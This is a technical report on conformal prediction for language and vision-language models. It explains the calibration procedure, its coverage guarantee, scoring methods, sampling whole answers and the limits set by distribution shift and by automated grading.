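# Conformal prediction sets for language and vision-language models under distribution shift

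## Prediction sets and what they guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers and bounds how often such sets miss the correct answer. The user picks an error level, α, which is the share of misses they will accept. With α = 0.1, at least nine sets in ten contain the correct answer, on average. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026). It requires no assumption about how the model works or how good it is, but new questions must resemble the labelled ones used for calibration. Much of the difficulty with the method comes from that condition.

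This report covers two families of models. A large language model (LLM) is trained to generate text from text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A vision-language model (VLM) relates images and text, and VLMs come in two kinds. Generative VLMs take an image and a question and write an answer, much as an LLM does. Zero-shot classifiers choose from a list of text labels, such as "a photo of a squirrel". The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It converts the image and each label into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose numbers lie closest to the image's. "Zero-shot" means that the user can supply new labels without training the model on examples of them.

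LLMs and generative VLMs hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that is false or unsupported by the image or source it should be based on. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas et al., 2024) lists hallucination among the main reasons language systems need a reliable measure of uncertainty. A hallucinated answer reads just like a correct one, so the reader needs another way to tell them apart.

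### Why a confidence figure is not enough

A model's stated confidence is the easiest sign to get, since the model will give a percentage when asked, but that percentage is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which differs from how often those people are right.

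Measurements on recent models are more mixed than that argument alone suggests. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then assign a probability to each. The probabilities were far too high, though the model tended to give higher ones to the conjectures it went on to resolve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study of how six frontier models guess an author's age, found that for five of them stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored stated confidence on a small private set of multiple-choice questions and found two models better calibrated than its human tester and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently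 underconfident. Because the error varies in both size and direction between models, no fixed adjustment, such as subtracting ten percentage points, will correct it for all of them.

Probabilities can also be taken directly from the model, without relying on the text it generates. For a multiple-choice question, these are the probabilities of the option letters; for CLIP, they are calculated from how closely each label matches the image. Both usually go through the softmax, a formula that turns a list of raw scores into positive numbers adding up to one. The resulting probabilities can still be wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) treats softmax outputs as a heuristic that may be badly overfitted to the training data. If a model assigns option A a probability of 0.62, only labelled data can show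 whether 62% of such answers are correct. The way the model was trained matters too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites an account by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning a model on example answers tends to keep its confidence calibrated, while later training that optimises a reward pushes it towards overconfidence.

A prediction set is the set of candidate answers that a method returns in place of a single answer. Conformal prediction builds this set from the model's unreliable probabilities, but it uses them only to rank the candidates and chooses the cut-off from labelled data. If the model is overconfident, correct answers in the labelled data will often have low probabilities, so the cut-off will loosen and the sets will grow to compensate.

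### The procedure

Split conformal prediction, the version in general use, needs a model, a calibration set of n labelled examples that the model did not train on, and a nonconformity score. The score is a number that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly; one minus the probability of the answer is the simplest choice. The steps are these:

1. For each calibration example, compute the score of its correct answer. This gives n scores.
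2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this threshold q̂.
3. For a new question, score every candidate answer and keep each one that scores no higher than q̂.

Suppose that n = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores. Suppose this is 0.85. For a new question with four options, the model gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05, so the scores are 0.38, 0.79, 0.88 and 0.95. Only the first two scores are below 0.85, so the prediction set contains the first two options. An option needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included, a cutoff determined by the calibration scores and α.

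If the calibration set is too small, k exceeds n. There is then no k-th smallest score, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every candidate. This happens with fewer than nine calibration examples at α = 0.1 and fewer than 99 at α = 0.01.

"Split" and "inductive" conformal prediction are two names for this method, as Campos and colleagues note. The original version, called "full" or "transductive" conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is impractical for a model that takes months to train. The word "split" refers to dividing the available data between training and calibration. Users of a pretrained model can skip that division because someone else has already trained the model. They can use all their labelled examples for calibration, except those they hold back for testing.

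### Why it works

The proof of the guarantee also explains nearly everything that can go wrong later. The n calibration scores and the still-unknown score of the new question's correct answer make n+1 numbers. Assume for now that no two are equal. If the new question is the same sort of question as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n+1).

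The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at most q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score. So coverage is k/(n+1), and since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1−α. Rounding up adds less than one, so coverage is also at most 1−α+1/(n+1). In the example, coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. With 500 calibration examples, coverage is between 90% and 90.2%.

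If scores can tie, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can then exceed the usual upper bound by up to the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. This is a real possibility when scores take only a few values. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound, though Angelopoulos and Bates remark that people usually don't bother.

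The n+1 in the formula matters when n is small. With ten calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives the tenth smallest score as the threshold, and the correct answer to a new question has a 10/11 chance, about 91%, of scoring at or below it. Using n instead would give the ninth smallest score. Nine of the ten calibration answers fall at or below that score, but the chance for a new question is only 9/11, about 82%.

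This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A terrible model, or a score made of random noise, still yields sets with the right coverage, but the sets are large and useless. A method that ignores the question can reach 90% coverage by returning every option nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. Coverage figures therefore mean little without set size, the number of answers in the set, because smaller sets are more useful at equal coverage.

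The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Most experiments on language models are of the second kind, since researchers shuffle a benchmark, calibrate on one part and test on the rest. The shuffle makes the two parts exchangeable whatever the benchmark contains. Coverage near 90% in such an experiment is therefore mostly a check that the code is correct, and is weak evidence about coverage on questions from other sources.

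The guarantee can also fail in two less obvious ways, even if the questions don't change. The first involves pretraining. The calibration examples and the new ones must be exchangeable given whatever the model trained on. If the model has already seen the calibration benchmark but not the new questions, its correct answers on the benchmark are likely to score too well, and the threshold will be too low. Campos and colleagues mention such contamination as a known problem for evaluation in general, and it would hurt calibration for the same reason. The second involves reusing the calibration set. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a user who calibrates two models and keeps whichever had the lower error on the calibration data. Each model's sets have valid coverage on their own, but the guarantee no longer holds after the user chooses between them, because the choice depends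 on the calibration answers and not on the new one.

### Three common scores

Since any score gives coverage, the choice of score depends on how large the sets are and which inputs have sets that omit the correct answer. Experiments on language and vision-language models mostly use three scores.

LAC ("least ambiguous classifier") is the score from the worked example: one minus the probability of the label. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that as the model's probabilities approach the true ones, LAC gives the smallest average set of any method with the same coverage. (They use minus the probability, which ranks the candidates in the same order and gives the same sets.) However, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, LAC tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. It can also return an empty set. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the options have probabilities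 of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the lowest score is 0.6, so no option qualifies.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are based on a procedure that would work if a model's probabilities were exactly right. One could add answers to the set, from most to least likely, until their total probability reached 0.9, and the set would have at least 90% coverage on every question. Real probabilities are off, so APS calibrates the stopping point. It scores each label by the total probability of that label and all others at least as likely. An overconfident model might end up with a threshold of 0.97 instead of 0.9.

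RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty for rank to the APS score. With labels ranked from most to least likely, the penalty is λ × max(0, rank − r), where the user sets the weight λ and the rank r after which it begins. A classifier with a thousand labels spreads small and mostly meaningless probabilities over hundreds of them, and APS may include many of these before its total reaches the threshold. The penalty raises the scores of low-ranked labels, so fewer of them enter the set. It has little effect with four options, because there are few unlikely labels to exclude. The user should fix λ and r in advance or on separate data, for the reason given above about reusing the calibration set.

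For the four options of the worked example, with λ = 0.1 and r = 2 for RAPS, the scores are:

| Option | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The columns are not comparable, and each score needs its own threshold from the calibration set. Some variants also share a name. If the APS threshold is 0.90, keeping every option that scores at most 0.90 gives A and B. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid empty sets by also including the option at which the running total reaches the threshold, which here adds C. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the label's own probability out of its score, so the top option always scores zero and is always included. All three variants keep the 1−α guarantee, but average set sizes from two papers that both report "APS"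 may not measure quite the same thing.

### Coverage on average, by class and by case

The guarantee so far is of marginal coverage, which is the probability that the set contains a correct answer, averaged over all questions and calibration sets. Any one calibration set gives coverage somewhat above or below the target, by an amount that depends on its size. The misses can also be concentrated on one kind of question. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. A method that always covers the large group and never covers the small one has 90% marginal coverage.

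Class-conditional coverage is a stricter standard that requires coverage of at least 1−α for each true label separately. For example, if a medical classifier returns "normal" or "cancer" and cancer is rare, prediction sets that nearly always omit "cancer" can still have excellent marginal coverage. To achieve class-conditional coverage, each label gets its own threshold, computed only from the calibration examples with that true label. This works even though the true label of a new case is unknown, because each candidate label is compared with its own threshold. The rank argument then applies within each class.

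Setting a separate threshold for each label requires enough calibration examples of every label. A label with fewer than about 1/α examples has an infinite threshold and enters every set. At α = 0.1, a CLIP-style classifier with a thousand labels therefore needs at least nine labelled images per label, or 9,000 in all, before every label can be excluded from a set. Thresholds can also be set separately for groups that are identifiable from the input, such as the subject of an exam question. Open-ended questions often have no natural list of classes, and the option letters of a multiple-choice test are a poor substitute because questions that share the answer B are not otherwise alike.

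Users would like 90% coverage for the specific question they ask, but without further assumptions a method can guarantee this only by returning useless sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input ever comes up twice. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, there is a second distribution identical to the real one except that, with some tiny probability ε, the question is exactly x and the correct answer is y. A method that guarantees coverage for every input under every distribution must include y at x with probability at least 1−α (here 90%) under this second distribution. But a calibration set of n examples contains the rare case with probability at most nε, so the method behaves almost identically under the real distribution and must include y there too. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and y can be any answer, every answer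 must be in the set at x with probability at least 1−α, which is no better than ignoring the question and returning all the answers 90% of the time.

Text is not continuous, so one could in principle keep a separate threshold for each distinct question. But almost no question recurs word for word, so each would have at most one calibration example, and the thresholds would all be infinite. The proof no longer applies under assumptions that rule out its strange second world, for instance that similar questions have similar answers. Settling for coverage within every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of inputs doesn't help much. Running the ordinary method at α = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 is a crude way to get this coverage, and for numerical answers Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on set size that, when the model is good, is close to the size of the sets this method produces.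 Coverage for groups that the user names in advance is attainable, and is usually the most one can ask for.

### When new questions differ from the old ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or scores seen at calibration and those encountered in use. The coverage proof relies on a new score being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, which no longer holds under shift. Three kinds of shift come up repeatedly.

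- **Covariate shift:** the mix of questions or images changes while the relation between each one and its correct answer stays fixed, as when a hospital calibrates on scans of which half show infants and then uses the model where 5% do, an example from Angelopoulos and Bates.
- **Label shift:** the correct answers change in frequency while the inputs that go with each answer keep their distribution, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.
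- **A change in the relation between question and answer:** the same input now has a different correct answer, as when a new guideline replaces the recommended treatment.

If the new questions are harder for the model, their correct answers will tend to rank near the top, above the threshold, and coverage will drop below 1−α. The theory so far does not limit the size of this drop, so researchers have to measure it. If the new questions are easier, coverage rises and the sets are larger than they need to be. Researchers cannot tell which has happened from the calibration scores alone, because those scores all come from the old questions. Changing the model, its settings or the wording of the prompt can also lower coverage, even if the questions stay the same, because the threshold was set using the old scores.

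## Building prediction sets from a model's answers

Split conformal prediction needs a list of candidate answers and a score for each one. A multiple-choice question comes with the list, and the model's probabilities supply the scores. For an open question, researchers also have to get the list from the model, usually by asking it the question many times. The correct answer may then be missing from the list because the model never gave it, a kind of failure that the basic theory does not include.

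### Questions with listed options

Before an LLM generates a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher puts the question and its options in the prompt and reads only the logits of the option letters. Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 3.1, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.6. The softmax raises e to each of these powers, which gives about 22.2, 7.4, 4.5 and 1.8, then divides each result by their total, 35.9, to get probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05. These match the earlier worked example, so the LAC threshold of 0.85 again gives a set of A and B. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method for both image labels and answer options. Ye and Wen have built prediction sets for visual question answering with generative VLMs.

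All of these scores come from one wording of the prompt, and another wording would give slightly different logits. A weak candidate whose logit varies widely can therefore get into the set by luck. In a toy example from Zeng and colleagues, a candidate whose logit averages 0 with a variance of 1,000 beats one that averages 1 with a variance of 1 almost half the time. To avoid this, they rank the candidates under several rewordings and give the best scores to those that stay near the top.

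Many commercial interfaces return text but not logits. A user can then ask the same question twenty times with random sampling and count how often each letter comes up. If A comes up 13 times, B five times and C twice, the frequencies 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 can be used as estimates of the probabilities. These estimates are coarse, since twenty samples allow only 21 values, and D gets a frequency of zero even if the model gives it a small probability. When the options are listed, this makes the prediction sets larger but does not reduce coverage. If the correct option often has a frequency of zero in the calibration set, the LAC threshold rises to one and every option enters the prediction set, including those that never appeared in the samples.

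### Why next-token sets become huge

The procedure also works for the next token of any text, because the vocabulary is a complete list of candidates. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tried this on Gemma-2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They used questions about short passages from the SQuAD benchmark and took the first token of the reference answer as the correct label. With APS at α = 0.1, the sets contained this token 91.2% of the time but averaged 847 tokens.

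The APS threshold here was a total probability of 0.9847. The top hundred tokens account for about 96% of the probability on average. After that, each token adds so little that reaching the threshold takes hundreds more.

Kotla and Kotla shrink the sets in two ways. They remove 1,847 control and placeholder tokens from the vocabulary, along with 198,432 tokens whose probability never rose above 1 in 100,000 on a thousand separate examples. That leaves 55,721. If the correct token is in this smaller vocabulary with probability p, coverage is at least (1−α)p, so losing 1% of the correct tokens would lower a 90% guarantee to 89.1%. They also divide the logits by 0.1 (the "temperature") before the softmax, which makes the gaps between logits ten times larger and piles the probability onto the top few tokens. With 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test questions, they report:

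| Variant | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain APS | 91.2% | 847 |
| Smaller vocabulary only | 90.8% | 142 |
| Temperature of 0.1 only | 76.4% | 3.1 |
| Both | 89.7% | 4.3 |

A reduction from 847 tokens to 4.3 would make next-token sets usable, but these figures need replication because some of them are hard to reconcile with the theory. Any fixed score, including one with a temperature of 0.1, gives coverage close to 90% when the threshold is recomputed for it. With 3,000 calibration examples, coverage of 76.4% is far too low to be explained by chance. The effect of the smaller vocabulary is also odd. An average of 3,247 tokens per question had a probability above 1 in 100,000, so the filter should remove very few of the 847 likeliest tokens, yet the sets shrank to 142. Kotla and Kotla also chose the temperature on the calibration set, which breaks the exact guarantee, though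 picking among five values with 3,000 examples should do little harm. Their comparison leaves out RAPS, whose rank penalty is aimed at this kind of long tail.

Even a small next-token set is of limited use to someone who wants an answer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the reported set contains "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three begin a phrase and are not alternative answers to "Paris". Coverage of single tokens also doesn't guarantee the same coverage of whole answers. If an answer has 20 tokens and the sets miss each one independently 10% of the time, all 20 sets contain the right token only 12% of the time. For open-ended questions, researchers therefore treat each complete answer as a candidate.

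### Sampling whole answers

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, but it is possible to sample answers from the model and calibrate the sampling. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, worked out how to do this. Their goal is a set with at least one admissible answer, meaning one that a stated rule accepts as correct, for instance because it matches a reference answer. For each question the procedure runs as follows:

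1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if the model's own probability for it, adjusted for length, is too low, or if it overlaps too much with an answer already in the set.
3. Otherwise add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set, such as the highest probability of any answer in it.
4. Stop if this score is high enough or after 20 samples. Otherwise, return to step 1.

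Suppose each sampled answer is admissible with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that k samples include no admissible answer is 0.7^k, which first drops below 10% at k = 7, so a rule that stops after seven samples would give more than 90% coverage. In practice this probability is unknown and differs from question to question, so the three cut-offs (for quality, overlap and stopping) have to come from calibration data.

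Sorting one column of scores can't set three cut-offs at once, so Quach and colleagues use a method called Learn Then Test. For each combination of cut-offs, it tests the hypothesis that the combination misses more than a share ε of questions, and it accepts the combination only if the number of misses in the calibration data is low enough to be strong evidence against that hypothesis. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are 500 calibration questions. If the true miss rate were 10%, 35 or fewer misses would occur only about 1% of the time, so a combination with 35 misses passes at the 5% level. A combination with 45 misses fails, although its observed rate of 9% is below the target, because 45 or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time by chance. Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the procedure applies a correction that keeps the probability of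 accepting even one bad combination below δ. From the accepted combinations, it picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none pass, it returns no sets.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on new questions is at least 1−ε. Ordinary split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. With δ = 0.05, the value Quach and colleagues used in their experiments, at most one calibration set in twenty leads to coverage below the target. This requires somewhat more conservative cut-offs. The proof also assumes independent draws from one source, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability.

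The method was tested on three tasks with models that are now old: chest X-ray reports (an image encoder joined to GPT-2 small), news summaries (T5-XL), and TriviaQA trivia questions (LLaMA-13B). The average miss rate over 100 random trials never exceeded the target, for targets that 20 samples could reach. On TriviaQA, sets scored by the model's probabilities were less than half as large, averaged over those targets, as sets built from a fixed number of samples. For the longer texts, set sizes were similar, but using the best answer's probability to decide when to stop sampling drew fewer unnecessary samples.

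### Scores when only the text is available

Conformal Language Modeling needs the model's probability for each answer. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses how often each answer appears among repeated samples, so it needs only the text. It groups the samples by meaning, because two answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" ten times, and seven answers mean 1989, two mean 1990 and one means 1991. The frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one minus the frequency would work as a nonconformity score by itself. ConU gives half the weight to this frequency and half to how closely the answer resembles all the groups, with larger groups counting for more. An answer close in meaning to a popular one therefore gets a lower nonconformity score than an outlier.

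For each calibration question, Wang and colleagues record the score of the correct sample closest to the reference answer. They compute the threshold with the usual rank formula and, for a new question, keep every sampled answer that scores no higher. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-2 (7B and 13B), LLaMA-3 (8B and 70B), Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. The questions came from TriviaQA, CoQA (conversations about a passage) and two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, whose answer options they left out. At α = 0.1, with ten samples per question, coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100%. Average set size ranged from 1.03 answers for LLaMA-3-70B on TriviaQA to 4.28 for LLaMA-2-7B on MedQA. Using the best-scoring answer in each set as the single answer raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MedQA from 38.7% to 43.9%, but no model gained more than 2.5 points on TriviaQA.

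Frequencies are misleading when a model confidently repeats the same wrong answer. Xu and Lu (2025), in *TECP*, cite this as a reason to use token entropy instead. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, and high if many tokens are about equally likely. Their score for an answer is the sum of the entropies at each of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score worse. Computing the entropy requires the probability of every possible token at every step, which few text-only interfaces supply, although Xu and Lu present the method as suitable for models that return only text. Entropy also probably doesn't fix the original problem, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is usually just as sure of each token.

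In TECP, Xu and Lu tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Vicuna families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and CoQA, and drew ten samples per question. For every model on both datasets, the sets kept about nine of the ten samples at α = 0.1, about five at α = 0.5 and about one at α = 0.9. Xu and Lu take the similarity between models as a sign that conformal prediction works for any model. A simpler explanation is that the threshold at α = 0.1 was close to the 90th percentile of the scores of all samples, right or wrong. In that case, about nine in ten new samples would fall below it whatever the model and however poor the scoring method. Xu and Lu mention calibrating on all samples as a permissible variant. Whatever the explanation, the coverage of 94% or more that they report under several splits of the data is unimpressive for sets that discard only one answer in ten.

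### When none of the sampled answers is right

A set made of sampled answers cannot contain an answer the model never gave. If 20% of questions have no admissible answer among their samples, coverage cannot exceed 80%, whatever the score and the threshold, because even returning all the samples fails on those questions. This limit does not apply when the options are listed, because a set of all the options always contains the correct one, although such a set is uninformative.

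ConU (Wang and colleagues) requires at least one correct sample for every calibration question and assumes the same of the test questions. TECP (Xu and Lu) removes all questions without a correct sample before splitting the data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have no correct sample. Covering 90% of the other 800 means covering 720 questions, or 72% of the original 1,000. Coverage for a user's new questions would be 72%, because nobody can apply the filter without knowing the correct answers.

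Wang and colleagues defend their assumption with an exchangeability argument. If all N calibration questions have a correct sample, then a new question lacks one with probability at most 1/(N+1). The argument does not hold here because the calibration questions were selected for having a correct sample and the new question was not. Selection can make a large difference. LLaMA-2-7B's single best answer was correct on 37.9% of MedQA questions, yet its sets covered 100% of the test questions. Without selection, that coverage would require the ten samples for every test question to include a correct answer.

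Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured how often a model's sampled answers include a correct one, which limits the coverage that a prediction set can reach. Each model restated the question in five ways and gave ten answers to each version. The 50 answers were then grouped by meaning and checked for a group that matched the reference. The main models were Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, tested on six datasets. The share of test questions with a match ranged from 21%, for Gemma on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, to 100%, for Qwen on a set of ambiguous instructions. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, coverage exactly equaled this share. In these cases the sets already included a match whenever the model had produced one, so a better score or threshold could not have raised coverage. Only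 two combinations reached the 90% target. Pooled over the datasets, the share of questions with a match rose only from 61% with Qwen3-8B to 66% with the larger Qwen3-32B.

Drawing more samples also raises the ceiling, and the number to draw can be calibrated. *Sample then Identify* (2025), by Qingni Wang, Geng and colleagues, does this for multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. In the sampling step, each calibration question's score is the number of answers drawn until an admissible one appears. Applying the usual rank rule to these scores gives the number of samples to draw for every new question. In the identifying step, a frequency-based score and a separate threshold determine which samples to keep. Each step has its own error level. If both are 5%, at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the sets should contain an admissible answer. The sampling step still depends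 on the model's ability to produce admissible answers. If 20% of calibration questions never yield one, no number of samples achieves a 5% error level.

### Guarantees that allow for the ceiling

Three recent methods keep the unanswerable questions in the data and change what they guarantee. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most direct approach, which is to calculate the lowest possible error level α and refuse anything below it. This minimum is the number of calibration questions that have no admissible sample, divided by n+1. Above the minimum, the method chooses the smallest sets for which the number of calibration misses plus one, divided by n+1, is at most α.

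This extra one makes the real floor slightly higher than the stated floor. With 50 calibration questions, 10 of them without an admissible sample, the stated floor is 10/51, or 19.6%, but the rule for choosing the threshold has no solution until α reaches 11/51, or 21.6%. With the 2,000 calibration questions in the experiments, the gap is only 0.05 percentage points. The floor is also an estimate. If 20% of all questions are unanswerable but, by chance, only 19% of the calibration questions are, α = 19.5% looks feasible but is not. It is therefore safer to set α somewhat above the floor, especially with few calibration questions.

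Li and colleagues tested five models (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Vicuna-13B) on six datasets of general, scientific, medical and financial questions, with 20 samples per question. Coverage generally fell short of the target when α was below the floor, and met it or stayed close to it when α was above the floor. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less. Removing parts of the score changed set sizes but left coverage about the same, as the theory predicts.

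Azizi instead uses a simple classifier to predict from the question, before any sampling, whether the model will produce a matching answer. The method calibrates only on questions that the classifier accepts, and its coverage guarantee applies only to new questions that the classifier accepts. If a share ρ of the accepted questions has no matching sample, coverage on accepted questions is between 1−α−ρ and 1−ρ. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, that is between 70% and 80%.

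The usefulness of this depends on the classifier, which so far is weak. Azizi reports average coverage of 0.74 on accepted questions and 0.65 on all questions, against a target of 0.9. Coverage is higher on accepted questions because the method selects those on which the model does somewhat better; it does not correct prediction sets that miss the answer. Both averages come from the 78 of 120 evaluations in which the classifier was usable. In the other 42, the classifier had only one kind of example or did little better than chance, and Azizi used the true labels instead. Still, the information is available before the model generates any text, so using it as a first check takes little compute.

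*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2025) keeps the full guarantee for any α by adding a candidate, "Everything Else", to every list. This label stands for all the answers the model has not given. A set that includes it is correct by definition, but the answer could then be anything, so the method aims to use the label as rarely as possible.

To decide when the label is needed, Noorani and colleagues estimate the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer is still unseen. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the number of answers that occurred exactly once divided by the number of samples. If three of ten sampled answers occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next sample will be new is 30%. They use the same idea to stop sampling once another answer would no longer reduce the missing mass by much. In tests with two LLMs on three open-ended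 tasks, they found that their sets needed the label much less often than those from earlier sampling methods at the same coverage.

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the model's next answer will be new, however, not whether any of its answers are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, its estimated missing mass is zero. The method's derivation assumes that the model's answers follow the true distribution of answers. When they do not, calibration still protects coverage, but only by adding "Everything Else" to more sets.

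A comparison by Azizi suggests that this matters in practice. He applied the missing-mass calibration to 50 samples per question across 29 combinations of model and dataset, counting the extra label as correct only if no sample matched the reference. The label appeared in 85% of sets, and coverage was 98.7%, well above the 90% target. His own detector, which learns from the sampled answers when a match is likely to be missing, used the label in 46% of sets, with 92.4% coverage. The Good–Turing signal alone was barely better than chance at distinguishing questions with a match from those without one. The gap may be smaller in an independent test or with the full missing-mass method, because Azizi was testing a rival to his own method and left out its adaptive sampling.

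The approaches are easiest to compare on one case. Suppose that the user wants 90% coverage and 20% of questions have no admissible sample:

| Approach | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Discarding those questions (Wang and colleagues; Xu and Lu) | 90% on the remaining questions and 72% overall |
| A floor on the error level (Li and colleagues) | A warning that 90% is out of reach, and a guarantee of just under 80% at best |
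| Predicting which questions are answerable (Azizi) | Between 90% − ρ and 100% − ρ on accepted questions, and a much weaker bound overall |
| An extra label (Noorani and colleagues) | 90% overall, with "Everything Else" in at least 10% of the sets |

The 10% in the last row is a minimum. Sampled answers can cover at most 80% of questions, so the label has to provide the rest of the required coverage, and the figure will be higher if the label is often added to questions that did not need it. For someone who can pass doubtful cases to a person, the extra label is probably the most useful of the four, because it marks the sets not to rely on. The floor is more useful earlier, when deciding whether a model is good enough for the job.

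### Who decides that an answer is admissible

All of these coverage figures depend on how answers are graded, and a program nearly always grades open answers. For TriviaQA, Quach and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. They accepted a news summary if its word overlap with a human summary reached a set level, and an X-ray report if a separate model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report. ConU and TECP accept an answer if a small language model rates its similarity to the reference at 0.7 or more out of 1. Li and colleagues do the same with a larger model.

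The guarantee applies to answers the judge accepts, so if the judge accepts wrong answers, true coverage is lower than stated. If the only accepted answers in 5% of sets are wrong, a 90% guarantee according to the judge is only an 85% guarantee of a correct answer. Similarity ratings are prone to this error because "the dose is 50 mg" and "the dose is 500 mg" are nearly the same sentence. If the judge instead rejects correct answers, true coverage is higher than stated, but the sets are larger than necessary and the ceiling looks lower than it is. A plot of coverage on the test set doesn't show either problem, because the same judge marked both the calibration and test answers.

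The strictness of the judge also changes the ceiling on coverage. When Li and colleagues varied the required similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, stricter settings raised the lowest achievable error level and generally produced larger sets. A researcher who cannot reach 90% coverage could therefore reach it by relaxing the judge, without changing the answers. People can estimate the correction by checking a random sample of the judge's decisions, but the sample has to include acceptances as well as rejections. Azizi used an LLM as a second judge to recheck answers that his matching rule had rejected, but did not check all those it had accepted. Rechecking rejections can only raise the share of questions with a match, so the true ceiling may be lower than his figures.

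## How the sizes of the calibration and test sets affect coverage

A user normally calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to every new question. The guarantee of at least 1−α coverage applies to the average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, and it holds for any number n of calibration examples, even ten. It does not limit how far one user's coverage may be from 1−α, which depends on n. How precisely a researcher can measure coverage also depends on m, the number of test examples. Papers sometimes confuse these issues, for instance by treating an average error close to α as a sign that a small calibration set is enough.

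### How far one calibration set can stray

We assume that examples are drawn independently from one source and that no two scores tie. A threshold's coverage is the share of all possible questions whose correct answer scores at or below it. Coverage is therefore the threshold's percentile among all possible correct-answer scores, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The percentiles of the n calibration scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for any model and scoring method. Because the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, coverage varies between calibration sets as the k-th smallest of n such random numbers.

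That k-th smallest number is below some value t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are below t. Each number is below t with probability t, so the chance of this is the same as the chance of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. The k-th smallest number therefore has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is p = k/(n+1), the average coverage derived earlier, and its variance is p(1−p)/(n+2).

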